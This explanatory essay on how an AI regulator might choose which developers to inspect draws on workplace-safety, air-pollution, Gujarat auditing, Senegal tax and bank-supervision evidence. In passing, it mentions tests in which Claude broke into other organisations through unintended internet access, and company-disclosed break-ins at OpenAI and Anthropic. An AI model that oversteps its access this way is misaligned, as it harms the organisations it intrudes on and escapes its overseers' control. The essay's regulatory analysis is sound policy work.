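An AI regulator with thirty developers has too few to train a causal forest, so it will have to judge case by case how much an inspection would reduce harm. Suppose one developer, Elm, has a very capable model and already spends heavily on safety. There is a 1% chance this year that the model causes €5 billion of damage, an expected harm of €50 million. Inspectors would mostly tell Elm things it already knows, so a visit would reduce that harm by only 2%, or €1 million. Another developer, Hazel, has a weaker model with a 1% chance of causing €500 million of damage, so its expected harm is only €5 million. But nobody at Hazel has tested the model for misuse. An inspection would get Hazel to start, reducing its expected harm by 40%, or €2 million. The regulator would therefore do more good by inspecting Hazel, even though Elm's expected harm is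 ten times as large.

The objection is that €5 billion may be far too low an estimate of the worst damage an advanced model could do. If the damage at Elm could reach €100 billion, the same 2% is worth €20 million, ten times the value of visiting Hazel. Elm becomes the better choice once the possible damage exceeds €10 billion. For a regulator worried about catastrophes, this is a strong reason to keep returning to the largest developers even when each visit achieves very little.

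The case for visiting Elm works only if the 2% is real, and no regulator can measure the difference between 2% and zero at one company. Before the visit, the regulator can ask its inspectors to name something Elm might do differently afterwards. If they can't, the case rests on a made-up percentage.

Inspectors might well find problems at a developer that spends heavily on safety, because the spending doesn't mean that it has fixed the easy ones. An inspector who read the set-up of the tests in which Claude broke into other organisations could perhaps have noticed the unintended internet access in an afternoon.

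Workplace evidence is mixed on whether large organisations are harder to improve. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that inspections with penalties prevented injuries at smaller workplaces but not at those with more than 250 workers. Yet in the SST data, choosing sites by their number of injuries, which tends to select large ones, did much better than OSHA's rule. A regulator can't learn much about Elm from either result, but together they are a reason not to assume that big developers can't be improved.

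Regression to the mean will also make it hard to tell whether a visit worked. If OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer incidents in 2027 than in 2026, the AI Office's questions may be the reason, or 2026 may simply have been a bad year. The Office could judge this better if it also tracked similar developers that it hadn't questioned.

### The reward for reporting less

SST relies on injury data that employers report themselves, so an honest employer with many injuries can be inspected as a result, while a less honest one can omit injuries or submit nothing. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully. Such targeting also misses firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reports and firms with dangerous conditions that haven't seriously hurt anyone yet.

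Between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit their required yearly reports, according to a government audit described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA couldn't tell which establishments had to report, so it couldn't remind specific employers or effectively penalise them.

There is less evidence that employers falsify their figures to avoid SST. Johnson and colleagues found no excess of sites just below the cut-offs, and earlier OSHA audits had found little misreporting. Employers would have struggled to know which figures would keep them below the cut-offs, because the cut-offs changed and OSHA applied them to figures from two years before. Employers could evade a fixed, published cut-off much more easily.

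Choosing AI developers by their incident reports carries the same risk, and random samples like OSHA's two are an inexpensive partial remedy. Each year, the AI Office could check a few randomly chosen developers that have reported no incidents, and ask to see the logs where an incident would have appeared. That would make it riskier for a developer to stop looking for incidents or to keep quiet about those it found.

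## US air pollution: more inspections for past violators

Many regulators inspect a firm more often after they catch it breaking the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state partners do this under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The theory behind the practice began as an attempt to explain why most firms seemed to comply with pollution rules even though inspectors seldom visited and fines were small when regulators imposed them at all. Becker's model implied that most firms would ignore the rules under those conditions. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, suggested that firms feared both the fine and the closer scrutiny that follows a violation.

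### A firm that wants to be left alone

In Harrington's model, inspectors visit one group of firms rarely and a second group often. A firm caught violating the rules in the first group moves to the second, and it can return only by passing an inspection.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 per period and the fine is 15 in both groups. Inspectors visit each firm with probability 0.1 in the light group and 0.5 in the close group. A firm in the close group that passes an inspection returns to the light group immediately. Firms count a cost in the next period as 0.9 of the same cost today.

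In the light group, a violation brings an expected fine of only 1.5, so firms violate. In the close group the expected fine is 7.5, which is still less than the 10 it costs to comply, so in a one-period game a firm would violate there too. But over repeated periods, a firm that keeps violating stays in the close group, while complying gives it an even chance each period of returning to the light group, where it can violate at a lower expected fine.

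To see which plan is best, let L be the firm's total discounted cost from the light group onwards and C its cost from the close group onwards. If it violates in the light group and complies in the close one, then

L = 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.9L + 0.1C)

C = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5L + 0.5C)

The solution is L ≈ 27.0 and C ≈ 40.2. A firm in the close group would pay a total of 75 if it always violated, at 7.5 per period, and 100 if it always complied. Both totals are higher than C, so the firm complies for as long as it is closely watched. The general formula in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) implies that it would do so even if complying cost 21.7 per period, almost three times the expected fine. Economists call this extra deterrence "leverage."

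In the long run one sixth of the firms are in the close group, because firms enter it at a rate of 0.1 and leave at a rate of 0.5. One sixth of firm-periods are therefore compliant. The average inspection rate is also one sixth (5/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.5). If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate, the expected fine would be 2.5 and no firm would comply.

In this example, the firms in good standing are the ones that break the rules. A typical firm violates for ten periods, gets caught, complies for two periods and then starts violating again, so it complies one sixth of the time. The example shows why a firm might comply even when the fine alone is too small to make it, but this compliance rate is far below the high rates Harrington wanted to explain. In his model, those would have to come partly from firms that find compliance cheap.

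### Entering the watched group by lottery

The regulator in the example is also wasting inspections. It could follow Lando and Shavell's advice to concentrate enforcement, and get a quarter of the firms to comply by choosing them permanently and inspecting them at a rate of two thirds. Harrington's scheme does better with lower inspection rates, since firms in the close group would comply at a cost of up to 21.7 and compliance costs them only 10.

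Friesen looked for the two-group scheme that needs the fewest inspections. Her answer was to move firms into the close group at random, without inspecting the light group at all. Firms still leave only by passing an inspection. This is what each approach needs in order to get one sixth of the firms to comply, with the costs and fine in the example:

| Rule | Inspection rates | Average rate across all firms |
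|---|---|---|
| Harrington's groups, original rates | 10% and 50% | 16.7% |
| The same sixth of firms every period | 66.7%, and none for the rest | 11.1% |
| Harrington's groups, lower rates | 6% and 30% | 10.0% |
| Friesen's lottery | 0% and 26% | 4.3% |

Half of the inspections in Harrington's scheme go to the light group, where they deter nobody and only identify firms to move to the heavy group. A lottery that moves about 5% of the light group each period has the same effect without inspecting anyone in that group.

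But Friesen's lottery can't produce very high compliance, or any compliance if the rules cost firms too much compared with the fine. If the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, neither scheme has any advantage over a single inspection rate. A firm that always complies pays 10 in either group, so the threat of being moved gives it no reason to comply. The regulator must therefore make the expected fine in the light group at least 10, which takes an inspection rate of two thirds. Leverage can't replace frequent inspection for rules that no developer should ever break, such as a ban on releasing a model without testing it for dangerous abilities.

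Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, criticised Harrington's model for assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Harrington's results don't necessarily hold without those assumptions.

### Laboratory and field tests

In a laboratory experiment, people responded to leverage, but less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had 114 students act as firms, each deciding 61 times whether to comply. In the version most like the example, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the close group was 150. The theory predicts no compliance in the light group and full compliance in the close group, but the students complied 11% of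 the time in the light group and 63% in the close group.

Participants did comply more when complying was cheaper and when passing an inspection was more likely to release them from close monitoring. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the pattern by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. A regulator should probably expect a sizeable minority of closely watched firms to keep violating, even if its rates are right in theory. Cason and Gangadharan also describe an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which Friesen's rule needed only slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's. The large saving in the table may therefore not hold with real people.

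The field evidence reviewed in the paper fits the model loosely. Regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in a violation. Inspections at Canadian petroleum storage sites reduced later violations only slightly.

Some theorists have proposed a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes record a violation by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. An AI regulator's tests will produce some errors, so developers need a way to leave the group.

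### High-priority violators

The EPA's version of the close group is high-priority violator status, which applies to plants with especially serious or repeated violations. These plants face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and they leave the group only after resolving every outstanding violation. One Texas oil refinery became a high-priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak that included benzene, a toxic chemical. When the refinery had a small release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. It made two investments in pollution control and left the group in 2013.

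The main study of the system is by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. They used records on 107,705 plants in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, which show how steeply enforcement rises:

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Ordinary violator | 23.4% | $610 |
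| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

Blundell and colleagues built a model because nobody has tested the system by switching it off for a random group of plants. In the model, a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment, weighing the price against the inspections and fines it can expect if it doesn't. The researchers inferred from plants' actual decisions how much investments, fines and the status itself cost them, then simulated how the same plants would behave under different fines.

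If all violators had faced the same fines, with the total collected unchanged, pollution damage would have been 164% higher. Keeping damage constant instead would have required fines 519% higher. In the working-paper version (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018), whose totals differ slightly, uniform fines raise the share of plants in high-priority status from 1.3% to 30% and more than double the number of inspections.

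The size of these effects depends heavily on how much plants differ. When the researchers assumed that all plants had the same average costs, removing escalation raised damage by only about a fifth. Differences matter because some plants fix a problem after a small fine, while others wait until the fines are large. A flat fine is too low for the plants that wait unless the regulator sets it high for everyone. So Raymond's objection to Harrington's assumptions is fair, but the differences among real firms may make escalation more useful.

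The working paper also found that doubling the fines for high-priority violators would cut damage by only about 3%, so the EPA seems to have been getting most of the available benefit already. The study is indirect evidence about whom to inspect, because its simulations changed the fines and the cost of high-priority status but not the inspection rules. They therefore don't show how much the extra inspections contributed.

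### Whether firms really complied

According to the records, plants were in compliance 95.6% of the time. But inspectors visited a plant in good standing only about once every three years, and some violations probably went unrecorded.

Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubt there was much of a puzzle. Norwegian firms had less than one inspection a year, few fines and few serious violations, which at first seems to fit it. But minor violations were common because the authorities were lax about them, and serious ones were rarer because the threat of harsh punishment was credible, as Becker's arithmetic predicts. A chapter of *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), a book on environmental rules, argues that noncompliance is worse than people think.

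If compliance really was high, escalation isn't the only possible reason. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) suggests that an agency may tolerate a firm's violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. Fining one firm may also deter others. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two thirds. An AI regulator might therefore improve compliance more by publicising its first fine than by watching the fined developer more closely for years. However, thirty developers with very different models may learn less from one another's fines than neighbouring factories do.

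### Cleaner air on monitored days

Compliance records can also be too favourable because firms know when someone is measuring. The EPA judges whether a county's air meets national limits partly from monitors that sample only one day in six, on dates it publishes a year ahead. A county that fails faces tighter rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to track pollution on the days when monitors that run one day in six were off. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where the EPA retired a one-in-six-day monitor.

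The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was over 7% after a month in which pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and there was almost none when the air had recently been clean. Local governments probably caused some of the gap, because they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy.

The gap also tended to be larger in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually run well below capacity and can reschedule work. Coal power plants can't easily do this because they often run around the clock. Similarly, an AI developer can tighten the filter that blocks dangerous questions on the morning of a test and loosen it the next day, but it can't retrain a large model just for that day. The regulator could therefore test a model's abilities on scheduled dates, and check filters and staff monitoring on dates that developers can't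 predict.

Zou notes that random dates could be hard to manage because people must collect and analyse the samples, and that a random calendar drawn up in advance might leak. More frequent checks are another remedy. Where monitors ran one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. An AI regulator could check filters every day fairly cheaply by sending test questions through an ordinary customer account.

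A regulator also has to watch for missing data. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for signs that local agencies had switched them off strategically, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. If a developer's safety logs have a gap, the regulator should ask what the model was doing during that time.

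### Missing documents and first disasters

Escalation suits violations that developers repeat, that the regulator can easily see, and that do moderate harm each time, such as missing documents. After a developer's first failure, the EU's AI Office could check its paperwork every quarter, raise the fine for each further failure, and return to normal checks once everything was in order. Most developers would probably fix the problem before the fines became large, which would save a small agency a lot of legal work.

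Cason and Gangadharan report that people in a tax experiment complied more when getting caught led to audits of their earlier returns than when it led to audits of future ones. They point out that a pollution regulator usually can't go back and measure last year's emissions. But an AI regulator can ask for documents and test logs from earlier years, so a developer caught once could have to account for several years at the same time.

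The system is too slow for serious dangers. In Harrington's example, a firm violates for ten periods on average before anyone catches it. If each period is a year, a developer will have replaced its models many times by then. Suppose a developer has skipped a safety test and its model, like Birch's, has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster. If the regulator has a 10% chance each year of catching the developer, there is about a one in six chance that the disaster comes first, even if a single inspection would end the danger. Escalation is lenient with first offences by design, but a first offence may cause a disaster, so the regulator has to inspect developers with such dangerous models closely whether or not they have a bad record.

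Escalation can also discourage firms from reporting their own violations. Suppose a firm in the light group discovers a violation that inspectors have missed. If reporting it brings no fine but moves the firm to the close group, the report costs the firm about 12, the discounted difference between C and L. If the firm keeps quiet and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the violation, the expected cost of the move is only 1.2. To make reporting the better choice, the fine for concealment would have to be about 108, more than seven times the ordinary fine.

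This is a practical problem for the AI Office, which sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins after both companies had disclosed the incidents. The Office needs to ask questions after a serious incident, but it could keep those questions separate from the developer's record. A developer that reported an incident promptly and fixed the cause would stay in the light group, while one that hid an incident or left the cause in place would move out of it. The threat of closer scrutiny would then give developers a reason to report.

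## Factories in Gujarat: inspectors' judgement against random assignment

Inspectors can work from a list of firms based on injury counts, risk scores or violation records. Many regulators have no list that good, so they let officials visit whichever firms they think need it. An agency can't easily tell from its own records whether its officials choose well, because it doesn't know what they would have found at the firms they didn't visit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the state's pollution regulator tested this by adding visits to randomly chosen firms.

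### Twice the visits, almost the same pollution

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. They studied 960 plants in heavily polluting industries. In the year before the experiment, the Board visited each plant 1.2 times on average, and it visited about 40% of them less often than the rules required.

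A lottery assigned half of the plants to receive extra inspections. Each of these plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. That averages about three a year. Recently retired Board staff made the extra visits, which raised the annual number per plant from about two to four, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group each plant was in.

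The retired staff found many violations, and the Board cited the plants in the extra-visit group more often. But it was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them, and their average pollution didn't measurably change. The share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 61%, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), but this rise is only weakly significant. The shares of readings below twice the limit and below five times the limit didn't change significantly, so any improvement probably came from plants that were only slightly over the limit.

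A citation by itself carries no penalty. Plant owners fear closure, and the Board can be persistent when it decides to act. It inspected one plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but the Board wasn't satisfied after two more inspections and ordered a second closure in May. The Board let the plant reopen in June, only after it had changed its production process.

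Most cases ended much sooner. At each step, the Board dropped the matter for about 85% of plants within the limit, and for about 70% even when the last reading was more than five times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to be penalised after a visit. Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits achieved so little because inspectors were sent to the wrong plants. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits that officials chose themselves.

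An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 plants each have pollution-control equipment that costs 30 a year to run. A plant runs the equipment only if it expects the yearly penalties for not running it to be more than 30. The regulator starts with 190 visits a year and then gets enough staff for 200 more.

| Plants | Number | Expected penalty per visit | Visits to each at first | With 200 more by lot | With 200 more to the fairly dirty |
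|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dirty | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Fairly dirty | 20 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Near the limit | 70 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the very dirty plants face expected penalties of 50 and run their pollution-control equipment, while the other plants do not. Assigning the new visits at random more than doubles the total number of visits, but the fairly dirty plants still face expected penalties of only 12, so no plant changes its behaviour. If officials send all 200 new visits to the fairly dirty plants, the expected penalties there rise to 44, and all twenty run their equipment.

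### What the officials knew

The real Board also concentrated its visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it chose to inspect half of the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. They also estimate that inspections chosen by officials caused three times more abatement (pollution reduction) than the same number assigned at random would have.

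That estimate comes from a model, which the researchers used to simulate the same plants under both ways of assigning visits. They never had one group of plants with only chosen visits and another with the same number of random ones. In the model, officials see part of each plant's pollution and visit more often where it looks bad. Each plant compares the cost of running its equipment with the penalties it would avoid. The lottery helped separate cause from effect because it raised the number of visits for reasons unrelated to how dirty a plant was.

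There is more direct evidence that the officials knew something about which plants polluted heavily. After the experiment, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and didn't give the Board the results. Among plants outside the extra-visit group, those with readings over five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections in the following year than plants within the limit, compared with an average of 1.4. The difference remained after allowing for the Board's own most recent readings, so the officials must have had other clues, perhaps complaints from neighbours or what they had seen on earlier visits.

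The clues were weak, though. In the researchers' baseline estimates, officials could detect less than 2% of the variance in pollution between plants that remained after accounting for basic facts such as region. The part they could see had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.87 for the part they couldn't.

Part of the threefold gain probably came from concentrating visits on some plants, rather than from the officials' poor information about which plants to choose. In the invented example, an official who knew nothing could pick 20 of the 90 less-visited plants at random and give each ten more visits. On average, four of the 20 would be fairly dirty and would switch on their equipment, compared with none when the lottery spread the visits evenly. The plants would have to know that they had been picked, as Lando and Shavell's argument for concentrated enforcement also requires. So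 a regulator that doesn't trust its officials' judgement may still get some of the gain by drawing a short list of firms by lot and visiting them often.

Duflo and colleagues also simulated how a regulator should divide its visits among 900 plants, depending on how much it knew about them. The less it knew, the more it should concentrate its visits on the plants that looked worst, because it could be less confident that moderately dirty plants would also respond. This holds for plants where one or two visits change nothing.

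### Tax inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

In Gujarat, officials did better than random selection. A risk score is harder to beat, and Senegal's tax administration tested one against its inspectors. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and an algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm looked for anomalies in firms' tax declarations and for conflicts with third-party data.

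The inspectors clearly outperformed the algorithm. Audits that the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors selected, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and didn't reduce corruption. A more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm would have detected only moderately more evasion. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a World Bank check of the results, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every exhibit in the main part of the paper.

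The gap differs between versions of the paper. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues put it at 89%. A still earlier version, *How To Target Enforcement* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), reported that inspectors chose larger firms than the algorithm did, but that the two sets of firms evaded tax at similar rates. Some of the inspectors' advantage may therefore have come from a preference for large firms, and that preference would be easy to write into a score.

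The 17-point difference matters because an audit that doesn't take place can't detect anything. Inspectors may also have worked less hard on cases assigned by a computer. A regulator that introduces a score or a lottery has to make sure its staff carry out the visits, as OSHA does with its random batches of sites.

Officials don't always do better than algorithms. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared the two at valuing property for tax in Senegal. The algorithms were more accurate and treated taxpayers more equally, and they did best when officials had no part in the decision. Officials did worse because their knowledge was limited, not because they colluded with owners. A likely reason for the difference is that a building's value depends mostly on features anyone can record, such as size and location, whereas a firm that hides income tries to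 keep the evidence out of the data.

AI developers are more like the firms than the buildings. There are about thirty of them, which is too few to provide much data for a score, and much of the relevant information isn't in any database. An official might notice that a developer has become vague about a test it used to discuss freely, or that three of its safety staff have resigned in a month.

### Why a regulator might still limit discretion

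In *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, his slides for the Senegal project, Bachas (2018) weighed the value of such "soft" information against the risk of misjudgement, bias and corruption. When officials can choose whom to inspect, a firm may pay them to leave it alone. Duflo and colleagues allowed for possible bribes when they estimated what an inspection costs a plant.

In AI, capture is probably a greater danger than cash bribes. Economists say an agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates, which can happen without dishonesty. The leading developers pay far more than the AI Office does, so an official who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to be gentle with it, even without an offer. The few people who understand how a large model is trained often learned it at one of the developers, and they may share their former colleagues' view of which risks are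 serious.

Officials tend to return out of habit to the companies they know, where they have contacts and understand the documents, so a developer that nobody in the office has worked with may go unnoticed for years. Governments can press a regulator to spare a national champion or target a foreign rival.

A regulator could deal with this by keeping staff who used to work for a developer out of decisions about that developer for a year or two. It shouldn't ban them from its staff, because it would lose much of the knowledge that makes discretion worthwhile. Someone who recently left a developer can still tell colleagues which logs to ask for and what a suspicious gap in them looks like.

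Written reasons are an easy safeguard. Before each inspection, the official would write down why the developer was chosen and what the inspectors expect to find. Managers could compare these notes with the results after a year or two. The same rule should apply when an official takes a developer off the list. That decision is easier to abuse because it produces no inspection report that could prove it wrong. The AI Office used this kind of discretion in August when it exempted developers in "close dialogue" from a safety letter.

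Rotating officials between developers every few years limits friendships but also loses knowledge. A staff of seventy can't include many people who understand, say, how to test a model for help with biological weapons. The Office could rotate the person who leads each case and keep the specialists in place.

Choosing a share of developers at random guards against favouritism and provides an unbiased measure of violations. Suppose officials choose ten of thirty developers for detailed questions each year, and a lottery adds four of the remaining twenty. A developer that an official is protecting has a 20% chance of being questioned in any year, and a 67% chance of being questioned at least once over five years. If its answers are bad, somebody will ask why officials had never chosen it.

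The evidence from Gujarat and Senegal favours letting officials choose most of the firms to inspect, but those officials had years of experience with the firms they chose. The AI Office has had its powers for four months. Its officials' judgement may be much less reliable than the Board's for now, so the share of inspections assigned at random could start larger and shrink if the officials turn out to choose well.

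### Auditors whom the factory hires

Regulators can also make firms pay outsiders to check them, as Gujarat has done since 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the Board. An auditor can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report. A plant that submits no report can be closed.

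In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the audit system was largely corrupt. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The researchers sent independent teams to measure the same pollutants at the same places and found that 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance. Many of the false figures were just below the legal limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent result.

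The researchers then changed the rules for about half of the 473 plants in the study, chosen at random. These plants were among the 960 in the inspection experiment. There were four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
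- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for them. Gujarat made the reform official in January 2015.

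Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more honestly at the plants it had been assigned than at those that had hired it. This is strong evidence that the arrangement caused the dishonest reporting, and that finding more honest auditors wouldn't have been enough to fix it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. With higher pay alone, a plant could still bribe its auditor. Repeat measurements alone would do little if auditors could still win their next contract through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

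### Evaluators whom the AI developer hires

AI developers often choose and pay the outside companies that test their models. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability may delay a launch worth billions, and the developer will remember this when it next needs an evaluator. Nobody has measured how much this conflict of interest distorts AI evaluations, and the distortion may be smaller than in Gujarat, where many auditors were in effect paid to sign reports, not to audit. But the incentive is the same, and strict rules on paper did not prevent distorted audits in Gujarat.

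Neither of the two US state laws discussed so far requires an outside audit. California's requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and New York's is mainly about reporting. In both states, a developer can therefore decide whether to hire an evaluator and which one to hire. A legislature that adds an audit requirement should also settle who chooses and pays the auditor, because a requirement alone would produce something like Gujarat's old system.

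The EU has part of the better arrangement, since the Commission picks the experts itself when it orders an evaluation and has to consider their independence. For testing that developers arrange themselves, the AI Office asked in its August letters how much access outsiders get. It could also ask what the developer paid and how many days the work took. In Gujarat, comparing the price with the cost of the work would have exposed the problem without any measurements.

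Assigning auditors at random will be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of companies can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and most of them probably already have developers as clients. If only three evaluators are qualified and two of them work for the developer, just one is left and the choice can't be random. A central fund would help, since a guaranteed fee that didn't depend on pleasing anyone might attract new evaluators.

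Repeating the measurements could be easier in some ways for AI models than for factories, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested. But an evaluator that would rather not find a dangerous ability can try less hard to bring it out and still report only true results. The second team therefore needs to choose its own methods and have at least as much time and access as the first.

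It also matters how the regulator picks which tests to repeat. Suppose there are ten evaluations of 50 tests each, and in three of them the evaluator misreported five tests. The regulator can afford to repeat 100 tests, and a repeat always exposes a false result. Repeating two whole evaluations chosen at random gives it a 53% chance of catching at least one of the three dishonest evaluators, while repeating ten random tests from every evaluation raises the chance to 97%.

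Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the Board could close a plant that did badly. New York can fine a developer only over missing reports or false statements, so a developer there could publish an honest evaluation with alarming results and carry on as before.

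## Bank supervision: dividing examiners by size and risk

Bank supervisors keep examiners working on the largest banks all year, without waiting for a tip or random selection, and visit small banks every year or two. An AI regulator could give the same year-round attention to the few developers whose models could cause the most damage. The banking record includes good evidence on what the extra attention achieves, and two failures in which supervisors paid a bank too little attention until it was too late.

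### Impact times probability

Supervisors commonly rank banks by expected harm, which is the damage a bank's failure would cause (its impact) times the probability that it fails. A bank with a 0.2% chance of failing this year, at a cost of €50 billion, scores €100 million. It ranks above a bank with a 5% chance of failing at a cost of €1 billion, which scores €50 million.

The US Federal Reserve mainly uses size to decide what kind of supervision a bank gets, and risk to decide how much. A simple, well-rated bank with less than $10 billion in assets needs an examination only every other year. A regional bank, with $10 billion to $100 billion, has one official in charge of its supervision, and examiners visit for particular examinations. A bank with $100 billion or more has its own team, which meets managers and reads internal reports throughout the year. Examiners also carry out "horizontal"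 examinations of these banks, asking several of them the same questions and comparing the answers. In 2014 each of the eight most important banks had a team of 15 to 20 people, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on what AI regulators could learn from finance and nuclear power.

A very large bank can get into trouble between yearly visits, and it is so complicated that a visiting examiner would spend most of the visit learning how it works. The same is true of some small banks, but keeping a permanent team of examiners there would cost more than it could save.

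### Northern Rock and the three-year gap

Northern Rock grew over a decade into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It funded much of this growth with short-term loans from other banks, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. When banks stopped lending to each other in August 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for help. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

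Northern Rock's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had formally reviewed the bank in February 2006 (Pollock, 2008, *FSA's many failings*). According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel decided that the bank merited the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three.

The FSA's internal auditors later went through its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007 and published a summary in March 2008. The Independent lists their four main criticisms:

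- The supervisors hadn't pressed the bank's managers about how changing markets could hurt its business model.
- The FSA's own managers hadn't checked the quality of the supervision.
- Too few people worked on the bank.
- The FSA hadn't made proper use of the information it had about risks.

*FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that supervisors had kept no record of some key meetings, so the auditors couldn't fully reconstruct why the panel had been so relaxed.

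The FSA seems to have known that a failure would be serious, since its auditors compared the case with those of other "high-impact firms", according to Accountancy Age's *FSA to consider Rock lessons*. It probably underestimated the chance of failure. If a panel is confident that a bank won't fail, multiplying the impact of failure by that low probability makes light supervision look reasonable however large the bank is.

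Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that three years between full reviews was far too long. A two-year gap wouldn't have helped, because the next review would have fallen in February 2008, five months after Northern Rock's rescue. Even with yearly reviews, supervisors would have had to spot the danger in the bank's borrowing in February 2007, while other banks were still happy to lend. Regular contact would have given them more chances to ask about it as markets worsened. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, reports that Sants said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

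### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its tier

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the US deposit insurance fund, according to beSpacific. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, shows how slowly supervision followed the bank's growth:

- **July 2018:** The Federal Reserve raised the line for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.
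- **2019 to 2021:** SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion.
- **February 2021:** SVB moved into the large-bank tier.
- **March 2021:** The San Francisco branch asked for 12 more supervisors, to make a team of 20. It got approval in June, but had only 15 people in place by December 2022.
- **July 2021:** The old team finished its last annual rating of the bank, "satisfactory", and was due to hand over.
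- **November 2021:** The new team sent SVB six findings about its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back.
- **August 2022:** SVB got its first ratings as a large bank, including "deficient" for governance.
- **10 March 2023:** California's regulator closed the bank, a day after customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion.

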